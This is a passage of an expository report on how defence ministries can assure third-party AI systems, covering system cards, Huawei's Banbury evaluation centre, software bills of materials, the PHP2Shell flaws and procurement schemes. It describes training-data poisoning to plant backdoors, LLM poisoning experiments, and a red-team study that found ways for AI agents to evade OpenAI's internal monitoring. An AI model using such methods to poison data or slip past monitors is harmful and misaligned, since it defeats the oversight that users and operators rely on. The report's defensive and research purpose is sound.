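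With direct access, ministry engineers can count the images, search them for copies of the test video and read the code for hidden connections to other computers. If they also have the weights, they can run as many tests as they like without asking the supplier. But they still have to trust that the integrator has shown them everything, and the weights are too opaque for anyone to find a backdoor just by reading them.

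An independent evaluator is useful if the supplier will not open its records to a customer, or if the ministry has no engineers to spare. The ministry then gets a conclusion without seeing the material behind it, so it depends on the evaluator's skill and independence. It should also ask what the supplier let the evaluator see, because an evaluator could truthfully report finding no sign of tampering after either a two-hour presentation or three months with the training logs.

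### The Alan Turing Institute's system card

The most common document is the model card, a short file describing a model's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. Developers publish thousands of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, built a system called Bailo that stores model cards in one place and requires a technical review and a policy review of each.

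In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) considered whether such cards are good enough for intelligence and security agencies that buy AI from companies. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One official complained that people can "just write down an opinion on the model card". Most cards do not separate claims from evidence, and suppliers tend to use them to pitch the product. A model card also describes only one model, but a product may link several and put some safeguards in the user interface.

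A system card covers the whole product. OpenAI published a long one for its GPT-4 model in 2023, but it had no fixed structure. Powell and Oswald point out that readers of such a document are easily convinced by the evidence in it and struggle to notice what is missing, so they proposed a system card with six fixed parts. Ideally, the supplier and the agency would complete it together. The last column below shows what a reviewer might find in an invented card for the drone-video tool.

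| Part | What it records | Entry that should worry a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | Version, purpose and licence; how heavily the organisation depends on the system; who fills in the card and who assesses it | The same officer does both |
| 2. Mission and law | Users, permitted and forbidden uses, alternatives without AI, legal basis; the agency completes this part alone | The integrator designed the tool to count traffic |
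| 3. Supply chain | Who led each stage of the work, with a contact at each organisation; origins of the data, hardware, computing power and models | The data vendor will not name its owners |
| 4. Performance and security | Test results broken down by condition, with reasons for choosing each measure; attack tests; remaining risks | The tool missed 43 of 100 vehicles in haze |
| 5. Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | The tool stores pictures of civilians indefinitely |
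| 6. Later changes | Staff training, monitoring, error reports, dates of updates and reviews | The integrator retrains every three months, but the agency reviews the card once a year |

Because the parts are fixed, a reviewer can see when a box has been left empty and can compare two products. Powell and Oswald want agencies to use the third part to identify supplier staff with a security clearance, who can discuss sensitive uses openly. They would also accept reports from visits to the supplier's offices as evidence.

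Powell and Oswald treat the completed card as the assurance case. This is a little generous, because someone can fill in every box without arguing that the evidence fits the intended use. For example, an excellent test result from Spain belongs in the fourth part even if the army plans to use the tool in Norway. Powell and Oswald wanted companion guidance to address this, including a list of approved tests and worked examples, but left others to write it. They also warned that assurance can turn into rubber-stamping if reviewers lack the skill or diligence to question what they read. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on the British government's website, lists as limitations that an agency needs considerable expertise and that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant.

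Timing also affects how useful a card is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which describes a prototype framework and its first trials with experts, concludes that assurance might be most valuable early in a project when money and staff are short. The integrator can still buy its images from a more open vendor at that stage, but after it has trained the model, the card can only record the problem.

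### What British defence has learned from its cards

The handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre includes templates for model cards and system cards. Whittaker describes the model cards as short documents on a model's purpose, performance and risks, which teams keep up to date so that others can trace the model's history and reuse it. The system card is meant to be the "single source of truth" about risks in the whole system and its surroundings. The handbook also sets out who should collect which evidence and when to refer a decision upwards, but its legal and ethical guidance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote. The cover note to the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* lists a template model card and sets of assurance questions among the supporting tools. Standard questions at least ensure that different project teams ask their suppliers for the same things.

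There is little public evidence of how well this works. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 review of its AI directive drew on statements from senior officers in 17 organisations, including the Army and the Hydrographic Office. The ministry praised some suppliers as exceptionally conscientious but found that suppliers' abilities varied. It encouraged teams to use model cards and a government questionnaire when choosing suppliers. It also warned that organisations without enough expertise to be good customers may duplicate each other's work, frustrate suppliers and end up with tools that their staff do not adopt. The review does not describe any case in which a card exposed a fault or stopped a purchase. There may have been some, but outsiders cannot tell whether the cards change decisions.

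In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a study of the difficulties of applying JSP 936. They worked through the directive's requirements and grouped the difficulties under eight themes, including whether the evidence and argument are adequate, how teams manage the evidence, how people and AI work together, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to apply it.

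Cockburn and Farrow analysed the text of the directive, so they can show where a team will lack guidance, but not how often real teams get stuck. Still, their first theme matches the weakness in the Turing template. A ministry can tell a supplier to complete a card much more easily than it can say how much evidence is enough. In the drone-video case, an official who must decide whether to reject a tool that misses 43 per cent of vehicles in haze will not find the answer in any template.

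### The centre that read Huawei's code

Britain went far beyond documents with Huawei, whose equipment ran in many British telecommunications networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until their vetting was complete, which typically took six months. The centre removed one recruit who failed vetting. These details come from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

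The arrangement protected both sides' secrets. The government was satisfied that the centre's new building was secure enough for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters approved the building to hold all of the company's source code. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre every year to check that it could work independently of headquarters. In 2018 they found only one minor problem, with getting information and equipment delivered on time.

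The centre's staff examined individual products and how operators had combined them into networks. They built copies of British operators' networks to test equipment in realistic surroundings. In 2018, when the centre had 38 staff, they completed 39 product evaluations and 3 network evaluations for five operators. The aim was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, judged the staff competent throughout.

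From 2014 an oversight board reviewed the results and reported to the prime minister's national security adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. In 2019 and 2020 the whole board, including its Huawei deputy chair, agreed reports that contained some very critical findings about the company. The board published its full analysis in both years, without a secret annex.

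The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre's work gave assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* lowered this to "only limited assurance", because the evaluators' work had exposed new risks.

A year later the board reported further significant problems in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the earlier ones. NCSC specialists had visited the company's offices in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and the board judged Huawei's plans to fix the problems inadequate. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the verdict of "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering and security competence. The board did not believe Chinese state interference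 had caused the defects.

In 2019 the centre evaluated 42 products and 4 networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records limited progress and again gives only limited assurance, meaning that the board could not fully vouch for Britain's ability to contain the risks in the long run. The board added that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* took the same findings to mean that all the perceived risks were manageable. A minister could have used the report to justify keeping the equipment or removing it, because nobody had decided beforehand how much assurance was enough.

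### Whether the code matched the product

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the binary file that runs on the equipment. An evaluator who reads the source code learns nothing about an operator's network if the equipment runs a file built from different code. To rule this out, engineers compile the source code themselves and check that the result is equivalent to the file in use, which they call binary equivalence.

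Huawei built its software in such a disorderly way that the centre could not make this comparison routinely. Some of the company's tools did not produce the same file twice from the same source. The evaluators had the code, the clearances and the skill, but for a long time they could not be sure that they were reading the right code. In 2019, nine years after the centre opened, the NCSC was still asking the centre for extra work on this problem, and the staff produced five reports on it that year.

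This was poor housekeeping, and other suppliers could easily have the same problem. A ministry that negotiates access to source code should first ask the supplier to rebuild the delivered file from that code while the ministry's engineers watch. If the supplier can't, the ministry may be paying people to study a program its forces do not use.

### Why Britain ordered the equipment out

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limit its share of the rest. In May the United States, which had already put Huawei on a trade blacklist, barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make the company's chips without a licence. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and the NCSC advised ministers that it could no longer be confident of managing the security of the new products. In July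 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027.

The order did not follow from the discovery of a backdoor, and the oversight board had no input into it. The technical argument was probably not the only reason for it, since the US government and a group of Conservative members of Parliament had been pressing for a ban. But the argument was serious, because the centre's knowledge came from years of work on particular products, and much of it would lose its value once Huawei replaced the chips inside them.

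The centre did what its designers could reasonably have hoped. Its staff found flaws that operators could manage, and the board could compare Huawei's promises with its progress each year. The lower verdict in 2018 also suggests that the safeguards worked, because the evidence against Huawei came from a centre it owned.

However, inspection could not make Huawei write better software. The centre's staff also could not prove that the code had no deliberate backdoor, because a programmer can make one look like an ordinary mistake. Each product was due for evaluation only once every two years, so operators could install many updates between evaluations. A foreign government also changed the supply chain in a way that the staff could not have found in the code.

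Operators still needed the centre while they removed the equipment. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), the board's seventh, records that the centre had a new direct owner and that Huawei had become its indirect parent.

### Inspecting a model

An AI inspector can confirm more easily than the Banbury staff that the system in use is the one examined, because model weights are a file that the buyer can copy and fingerprint. A ministry can quickly check the weights on its drones this way, but only if the supplier has delivered the weights, which cloud customers often never receive.

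Tracing the weights back to the training data is much harder. Engineers can recompile ordinary software from its source in minutes or hours, but retraining a large model may be very expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations will usually produce different weights. Inspectors therefore cannot check a foundation model's training records by repeating the whole process.

A small component is easier to check. The integrator could retrain the vehicle-marking component from its records while ministry engineers watch, and the engineers could then test the old and new versions on the same 1,000 vehicles. If both versions miss roughly the same vehicles, the records are probably genuine. If the delivered version ignores a painted symbol that the new one handles correctly, the engineers have reason to investigate. But if the poisoned pictures are still in the training set, both versions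 will have the backdoor, so someone has to examine the pictures as well. To trace where those pictures and the other components came from, the engineers need a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the product's parts.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies in 2026

A ministry has little chance of retracing how a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trained a foundation model. But it can ask what outsiders have found at these companies, and in autumn 2026 both gave outsiders more access than before.

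In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

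OpenAI set out a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It agreed a scope of work with each of four research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes an earlier example of this kind of access. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also learned that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. A customer would have been unlikely to find this gap by testing the finished product. OpenAI has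 since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. A redacted report is still useful to a ministry, provided the evaluator states which subjects the redactions concern. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the missing lines were about a product plan or a failed safety test, so they can't judge how much weight to give the rest.

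The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary and put into practice an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company will also choose, and presumably pay, its own auditors. By contrast, the British government vetted the staff and chaired the board of the Banbury centre, even though Huawei owned it.

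None of these evaluators works for a defence ministry. METR might establish that the developer of the tool's foundation model monitors its agents properly, which a ministry should want to know, but this would not show whether the model confuses a farm lorry with a missile launcher when it drafts a report. To find that out, the ministry would need an evaluator who investigates the ministry's own questions and has access to the integrator's product as well as the developer's model. Such evaluators may be hard to find. CETaS and CSEP's *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* identifies problems with both supply and demand in this market.

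### The case for trade secrets

Suppliers have good reasons to resist inspection. A company may have spent hundreds of millions of pounds training a model that anyone with a copy of the weights could use for free. A ministry engineer who inspects a model may later join a competitor. Each extra copy of the weights is also another target for hostile intelligence services, so disclosure can harm the ministry too. Officials told Powell and Oswald that worries about copyright and intellectual property keep suppliers from being fully open about their training data. CSIS adds that the British ministry's standard intellectual property terms were not designed for model weights or training data, so a supplier cannot be sure what it would be giving away.

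Some engineers would divide the assurance case into modules, so that a supplier can show part of it and keep the rest private. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how this works in factories. The maker of a sensor guarantees that it will correctly report whether a worker is in a certain area, as long as stated assumptions hold. One might be that an infrared camera can detect the worker's body heat through clothing. The manufacturer of the whole machine builds its own case on that guarantee and must make sure that the assumptions hold in the factory.

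In the drone-video tool, the integrator could guarantee a detection rate for the marking component, assuming the video is sharp and the drone flies below 1,500 metres. The foundation model's developer could guarantee that drafted reports mention every marked vehicle, assuming the marks are correct. The ministry would see how the guarantees and assumptions fit together, and neither company would have to reveal how it trained its model.

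Adler and Klaes, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, concede that this approach has limits, because organisations know different things and so find different flaws in an argument. A ministry analyst might know that the enemy has started to use inflatable tanks, which never occurred to the integrator's engineers. If the integrator hides the reasoning behind its guarantee, the analyst may never discover that the guarantee is based only on pictures of real tanks. Adler and Klaes call the conflict between intellectual property and safety fundamental, and say that assurance cases favour safety. A ministry can accept hidden modules where a wrong guarantee would do little damage, but for live targeting it needs someone to inspect them.

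The person inspecting a system does not have to be a customer's employee or take any material away. Powell and Oswald suggest contracts under which the supplier opens its intellectual property to auditors in a safe setting or through escrow, where a neutral party holds the material. The best evidence that a supplier can accept such terms is the Banbury centre, where for years Huawei let people with British security clearances study the code it depended on, in a building that met Huawei's own security requirements. An AI company that refuses supervised inspection by cleared reviewers cannot simply argue that inspection would destroy its business.

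A supplier could reply that Huawei was eager to sell to a large market, while it does not need one defence ministry's business. This is often true, especially of the companies with the most capable models. A small ministry may have to accept a warranty instead, a contractual promise that makes the supplier liable if its statement proves false. Powell and Oswald accept that warranties can sometimes make up for missing disclosure, but doubt that incomplete knowledge is good enough for national security. A warranty also provides compensation only after an operation has failed, which is too late to help the soldiers who relied on the tool.

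An official asked Powell and Oswald whether a company's refusal to say where its training data came from should be a red flag in defence. It should be a red flag for the headquarters that acts on live video, because poisoned training images could make the system miss an enemy column. The training school can tolerate the refusal, just as it can tolerate not knowing who owns the data vendor.

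## Tracing the parts of a system

The drone-video tool contains work from many companies and volunteer projects besides the data vendor that will not name its owners. In a supply-chain check, officials find out what each part is, where it came from, who could have changed it on the way, and whether it has any known flaws. Vetting a supplier is a separate job that looks at the company's owners, its finances and the governments that can give it orders. A company can pass that vetting and still ship a software library that an intruder altered two steps earlier in the supply chain.

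MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025), a risk catalogue from an American non-profit that does research for the government, separates supplier risks from product risks. Supplier risks include poor cash flow and links to foreign intelligence services. Product risks are malicious tampering, counterfeits and poor upkeep. Services form a third group, which is useful for AI because a cloud customer may never receive a product to examine.

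### The drone-video tool, layer by layer

An invented parts list for the tool might look like this. Fine-tuning means further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

| Layer | In the tool | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A graphics processor and its built-in software | A counterfeit chip fails in the heat, or someone alters a unit on its way to the ministry |
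| Operating system | A version of Linux | Nobody installs the security updates, and an intruder uses an old flaw to take control |
| Open-source libraries | 240 packages that unpack video, draw the marks and so on | A thief steals a volunteer's password and publishes a malicious version |
| Foundation model | The language model's weights | The weights contain a backdoor, or the file carries program code that runs when someone opens it |
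| Training and fine-tuning data | The data vendor's vehicle images and 5,000 sample reports | Planted examples teach the tool to ignore certain vehicles |
| Hosting | The integrator's cloud service or a ministry server | An administrator copies the video |
| Update channel | The server from which the tool downloads new versions | An attacker sends every customer a false update |

A problem in a lower layer can undermine well-built layers above it. An intruder who controls the operating system can delete marks from the analyst's screen, however well the model recognises tanks. The update channel reaches every layer of software, and whoever controls it can replace a product that the ministry has already tested.

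The open-source layer often has the most parts, and the ministry usually has no contract with the people who maintain them. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than it should. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a small compression library that most versions of Linux use. Someone using a false name had helped the project for more than two years, become a maintainer and then put the backdoor into an official release. Vetting the company that sold the computer would not have revealed the backdoor.

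### Matching an inventory against known flaws

A bill of materials makes it possible to check hundreds of parts at once. It works in four steps:

1. While the integrator's build program assembles the tool, it records each component's name, version, maker and digital fingerprint, and which components depend on which.
2. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the people who run a public database give the flaw a number and list the versions that contain it.
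3. The ministry's software compares the database with the inventories of all the products the ministry owns and reports the matches.
4. An engineer works out whether each match matters. A flaw in the code for reading sound files is harmless if the tool never opens one.

ZAP (2026), a project that makes a free website scanner, describes a simple version of the third step. Many web servers disclose which version of PHP, a programming language, they run. The scanner compares that version number with a list of more than 60 known flaws.

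Version numbers can mislead, however. The makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, often repair an old version of a component and keep its old number. After PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in October 2026, a fully patched Ubuntu computer still reported PHP 8.3.6 (sonic0002, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The official fix for the 8.3 series was 8.3.36, so a program that compares only version numbers would raise a false alarm.

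Inventories can also be incomplete. Programmers sometimes copy a library's code into their own without listing it as a component, and Anchore's *Black October 2026* (2026) warns that scanners miss unlisted components. Anchore sells inventory tools, but the problem is real. Engineers can look for gaps by setting a test machine to block any program not in the inventory. A blocked program was either left out of the inventory by mistake or should not be on the machine.

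A bill of materials is the supplier's statement of what a product contains. The ministry can check the listed versions against reported flaws, and a match shows where to look. No match means only that nobody has reported a flaw in those versions.

Some suppliers object that attackers could use an inventory to find weaknesses in a product. A ministry does have good reason to guard its inventories closely, since together they map the weak points of its forces. But the risk is a weaker argument against making them at all, because an attacker who gets hold of the product can identify many of its components anyway.

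### Fingerprints, signatures and build records

The digital fingerprint in an inventory is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a formula calculates from the whole file. If one pixel or comma changes, the hash changes completely, and for modern formulas nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the delivered file's hash matches the one in the test report, the ministry has the file that the testers tried. A match proves only that the two files are identical. The ministry also has to get the original hash from somewhere safe, because an attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it.

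A digital signature connects a file to whoever released it. The integrator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To release an update, its staff compute the file's hash and use the secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature proves that someone with the integrator's secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

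A supplier's digital signature does not prove that a file is safe. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. They had broken into the system on which the company built its products, so SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

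Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. It identifies the source code, the build system and the build steps, and gives the hash of the finished file. With this record, the ministry can detect if somebody swapped the finished file, or if a developer built it on a laptop from unreviewed code. But the build system produces the record, so attackers who control that system, as they did at SolarWinds, may be able to falsify it.

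Reproducible builds can catch attacks that alter software while it is being built. Two independent teams compile the same source code on their own machines and compare hashes of the resulting files. Engineers first have to remove everything that varies between runs, such as the time of day, which Huawei had failed to do in some of its products. If the hashes match, the file comes from that source code, unless attackers got into both machines or into a compiler that both teams used. A second team with SolarWinds' source code could have noticed the altered update, but the same check would have missed the xz backdoor because the malicious code was in the official release and both teams would have built it in.

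### Why a model is harder to trace

The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for models and datasets. For the tool's language model, the integrator might record the developer, the version, the hash of the weights, the underlying foundation model and the fine-tuning data. Hashes and signatures work for weights as they do for any other file. If someone discovers a serious fault in a foundation model, the ministry can also use these records to find every product in its forces that uses that model.

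But the inventory does not show what the model learned. Suppose an attacker plants the backdoor that makes the tool ignore vehicles with a certain symbol on the roof. The attacker pays one of the data vendor's photographers to slip in 200 pictures of tanks with that symbol, each labelled as containing no vehicle. The vendor then computes and signs a hash of its 400,000 images, and the integrator lists the collection under the right name and version. Every check so far succeeds, because the attacker changed the data before the vendor computed the hash. Engineers also cannot check a large model by repeating its training.

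Inspectors can look at the pictures themselves. The planted ones make up 0.05 per cent of the collection, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors need to check about 6,000 pictures, which takes 50 hours at half a minute each. They also have to notice that something is wrong with a planted picture. A cleverer attacker would label the pictures correctly and change the pixels in ways that people do not notice.

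Some collections of web images are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that for $60 they could have bought enough expired addresses to replace 0.01 per cent of the pictures in a well-known collection of 400 million, or about 40,000 pictures. Hashes do help in this case, because if the compilers publish one for each picture, users can reject any that have changed.

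Nobody can read all the text that goes into a foundation model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes on text that included planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number was no higher for the largest model, which had about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. This backdoor was simple and harmless, and more dangerous behaviour may require more documents. Still, an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents has a much easier task than one who has to plant a fixed share of the training text.

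Detailed records become useful once someone discovers the poisoning. If the vendor catches the dishonest photographer and can trace each image to the person who took it, the integrator can remove that person's images and retrain the component. The ministry can then use its inventories to find every system that still runs the old version. If the records list the images only as "vehicle images, version 3", the integrator has to treat all 400,000 as suspect.

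### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. Makers of firewalls and other equipment also use it, often for the web pages on which administrators change settings. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in every version from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. News of them had leaked early. OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers, reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that the first apparent attempt to exploit the flaws came about 16 hours before the fixes.

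A ministry then had to find out which of its products contained PHP. If its staff had a complete bill of materials for each product, they could search for "PHP"; otherwise, they had to wait for the makers to tell them. Palo Alto Networks answered the same day in *Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). The flaws affected all versions of PAN-OS, the software on the company's firewalls, and of Panorama, which manages them, but not seven other product lines.

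Other companies took longer. *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a day after the fix, Fortinet had cleared 12 products and was still checking another 12, while Cisco was checking 31 products and cloud services. *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 26 October, Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB and others had confirmed that the flaws affected some of their products. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because the makers had to work out whether an attacker could reach the flaws in each product, which they could not learn from an inventory.

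An inventory would not have supplied the fix either, because owners of a Palo Alto firewall had to wait for the company to rebuild its software. On 26 October it had fixes for only some versions and planned to release the rest by the 30th, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026), a Japanese trade report. But a customer who knew about the problem could reduce the risk in the meantime by letting only trusted internal computers reach the firewall's management page. If the drone-video tool used PHP for its settings page, the headquarters could have disconnected that page the same afternoon. The training school's stand-alone computer could have waited for an ordinary update.

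*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto firewalls but not of any site that ran on WordPress, the popular website software. The first successful attacks therefore hit a product in which many buyers would not have expected to find PHP. Palo Alto Networks had also underestimated the danger. In its notice of 21 October, it rated the flaws as a threat only to its products' availability, meaning that an attacker could put a firewall out of action but not read or change anything on it, and suggested moderate urgency. A ministry that relied on this rating to decide what to protect first might have left its firewalls until later.

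Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted to "Black October". It may have, since the feared mass attacks had apparently not happened by 27 October (Alspach, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026), even though the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. A month later, however, attackers were combining the flaws with others to take over Palo Alto and Check Point firewalls, and in some of the Check Point attacks they then wiped servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026).

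ThreatRoundup also cites a count by the security company Eclypsium, which found that equipment makers published 38 notices of fixes for flaws attackers were known to have used between 15 October and 19 November, and that 33 of these notices concerned components someone else had written. A bill of materials lists such components. No public study seems to have compared buyers who had inventories in October with buyers who did not, so the benefit is an inference from the order of events. Buyers will have to repeat the search often. PHP's developers fixed another critical flaw on 19 November, and Cisco (2026) published its first notice about it four days later.

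### NATO's self-attestation

NATO has had supply-chain rules since 2017 for security products in the communications and information systems it buys. NATO (2017) requires the final vendor to sign a statement about its own supply chain, based on a template. The rules cover governance, manufacturing, logistics, the protection of NATO's information, buildings and staff, continuity of service, incidents, and the vendor's own suppliers.

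The advice to vendors includes tracking scrap until it is destroyed and labelling shipments with something like a barcode that does not reveal the customer, presumably so that a spy in a warehouse cannot tell which ones are for NATO.

However, outside audits are only a recommendation. The vendor must ask its direct suppliers to assess their supply-chain security, and should make their statements available to NATO. Under such rules, the drone-video integrator would have to ask the data vendor for a statement, but not the photographer's agency. The requirements date from 2017 and do not mention training data, model weights or software bills of materials, so a ministry that copied them today would need to add all three.

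### The American schemes

The US Defense Department's main scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers the computers on which they keep sensitive government information. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and level 2 has 110. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government assessors check. These requirements make it harder for a spy to steal plans from a contractor's network or alter code there. But the assessors do not examine the product's components, so a certified contractor could still deliver a tool that contains an old version of PHP.

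From 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an independent third-party assessment. Alspach (2026) reported in *CMMC* that the department suspended this phase in July and began a 60-day review to reduce cost and complexity for smaller firms. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the suspension followed complaints about the burden on small contractors. Contractors still have to assess themselves. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a department task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's long-standing problems.

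Another scheme, Software Fast Track, deals with the product. The Pentagon announced it in spring 2025 to speed up security approvals for software. As officials described it then, a supplier would submit bills of materials certified by a third party, along with evidence about its own security, and AI tools would help review them. This is much closer to a supply-chain check than CMMC is. It depends on accurate bills of materials, though, because a reviewer who sees only those cannot flag a component that the supplier left out.

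Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to write a framework of security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights. The framework has to address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and risks from insiders. Congress wanted it to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, which would spare contractors a second set of paperwork. But CMMC assesses whether a contractor protects its files, not whether the data in them has been poisoned. To do much about poisoning, the framework would have to require records of where training data came from and some inspection of the data itself.

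### Self-attestation and outside checks

Self-attestation is cheap, can cover thousands of companies at once, and gives the government someone to hold liable if a statement is false. In 2025 a Massachusetts defence contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a lawsuit that a whistleblower had filed on the US government's behalf. The company had given itself a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the correct score at −142, but the company did not correct its entry until almost a year later, after it had received a subpoena. The settlement may deter others, but for more than two years the Pentagon had a nearly perfect score on file for a company with serious security gaps.

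Many companies may be mistaken about their own compliance. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys in which contractors were more confident of their compliance than able to prove it. The firms behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell products or services that help contractors comply, so they benefit from such a finding.

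Outside assessors can find problems that questionnaires miss. techUK's *Supply Chain Security in Practice* (2026) collects cases that members of the British technology trade association wrote about their own work. In one, the consultancy Axiologik scanned the publicly visible systems of its clients' suppliers, without needing the suppliers' cooperation, and found critical flaws and stolen passwords that the clients did not know about. The clients had relied on questionnaires when they chose the suppliers and had no structured way to check them afterwards. In another case, the engineering company Amentum observes that compliance frameworks measure whether a safeguard exists, not whether it works. An outside assessor who only checked the same list would not learn whether the safeguards work either.

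Outside assessors are also scarce. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who said that the scheme had about 100 assessors and needed thousands. When the Pentagon wrote the rules, it estimated that some 77,000 companies would need an outside certificate every three years. With 100 assessors, each would have to certify about five companies a week. The Pentagon also estimated that each certificate would cost a small company a little over $100,000, not counting the security measures themselves. A large contractor can afford that, but a ten-person firm that makes one image filter may decide to sell to someone else.

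A ministry can reduce the cost by asking small firms for evidence that a machine can check. Free programs produce a bill of materials in minutes, and the ministry can verify hashes and signatures itself. It can also match the listed components against known flaws centrally, so that a small supplier has to investigate only the few matches that seem to matter. It can reserve outside assessors for the suppliers whose failure would do the most harm, such as those with access to the update channel of a system used in live operations. For the exercise-footage version of the drone-video tool, a signed statement and an inventory are probably enough.

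Volunteers who maintain open-source libraries have no contract with the ministry and no reason to fill in its forms, so neither a signed statement nor an outside certificate will cover them. The integrator chose to use their code, so the integrator has to check it. It can examine each new release before adding it to the tool, keep a copy of the last version it trusts, and perhaps pay a maintainer to fix any problems it finds.

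## Safety requirements in the contract

JSP 936 binds the staff of Britain's defence ministry, but not the companies that sell to them. The drone-video integrator must keep its tool accurate, report a break-in or check the volunteers' code only if it has agreed to. To make these duties enforceable, a contract has to state what the supplier must do, how the two sides will measure it, when it is due and what happens if the supplier fails. A promise of "high accuracy" is too vague to enforce. But the integrator could promise that if the tool marks fewer than 90 of every 100 vehicles in the ministry's sample for two months running, it will deliver a corrected version within 30 days or lose a month's fee.

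### Clauses that apply before delivery

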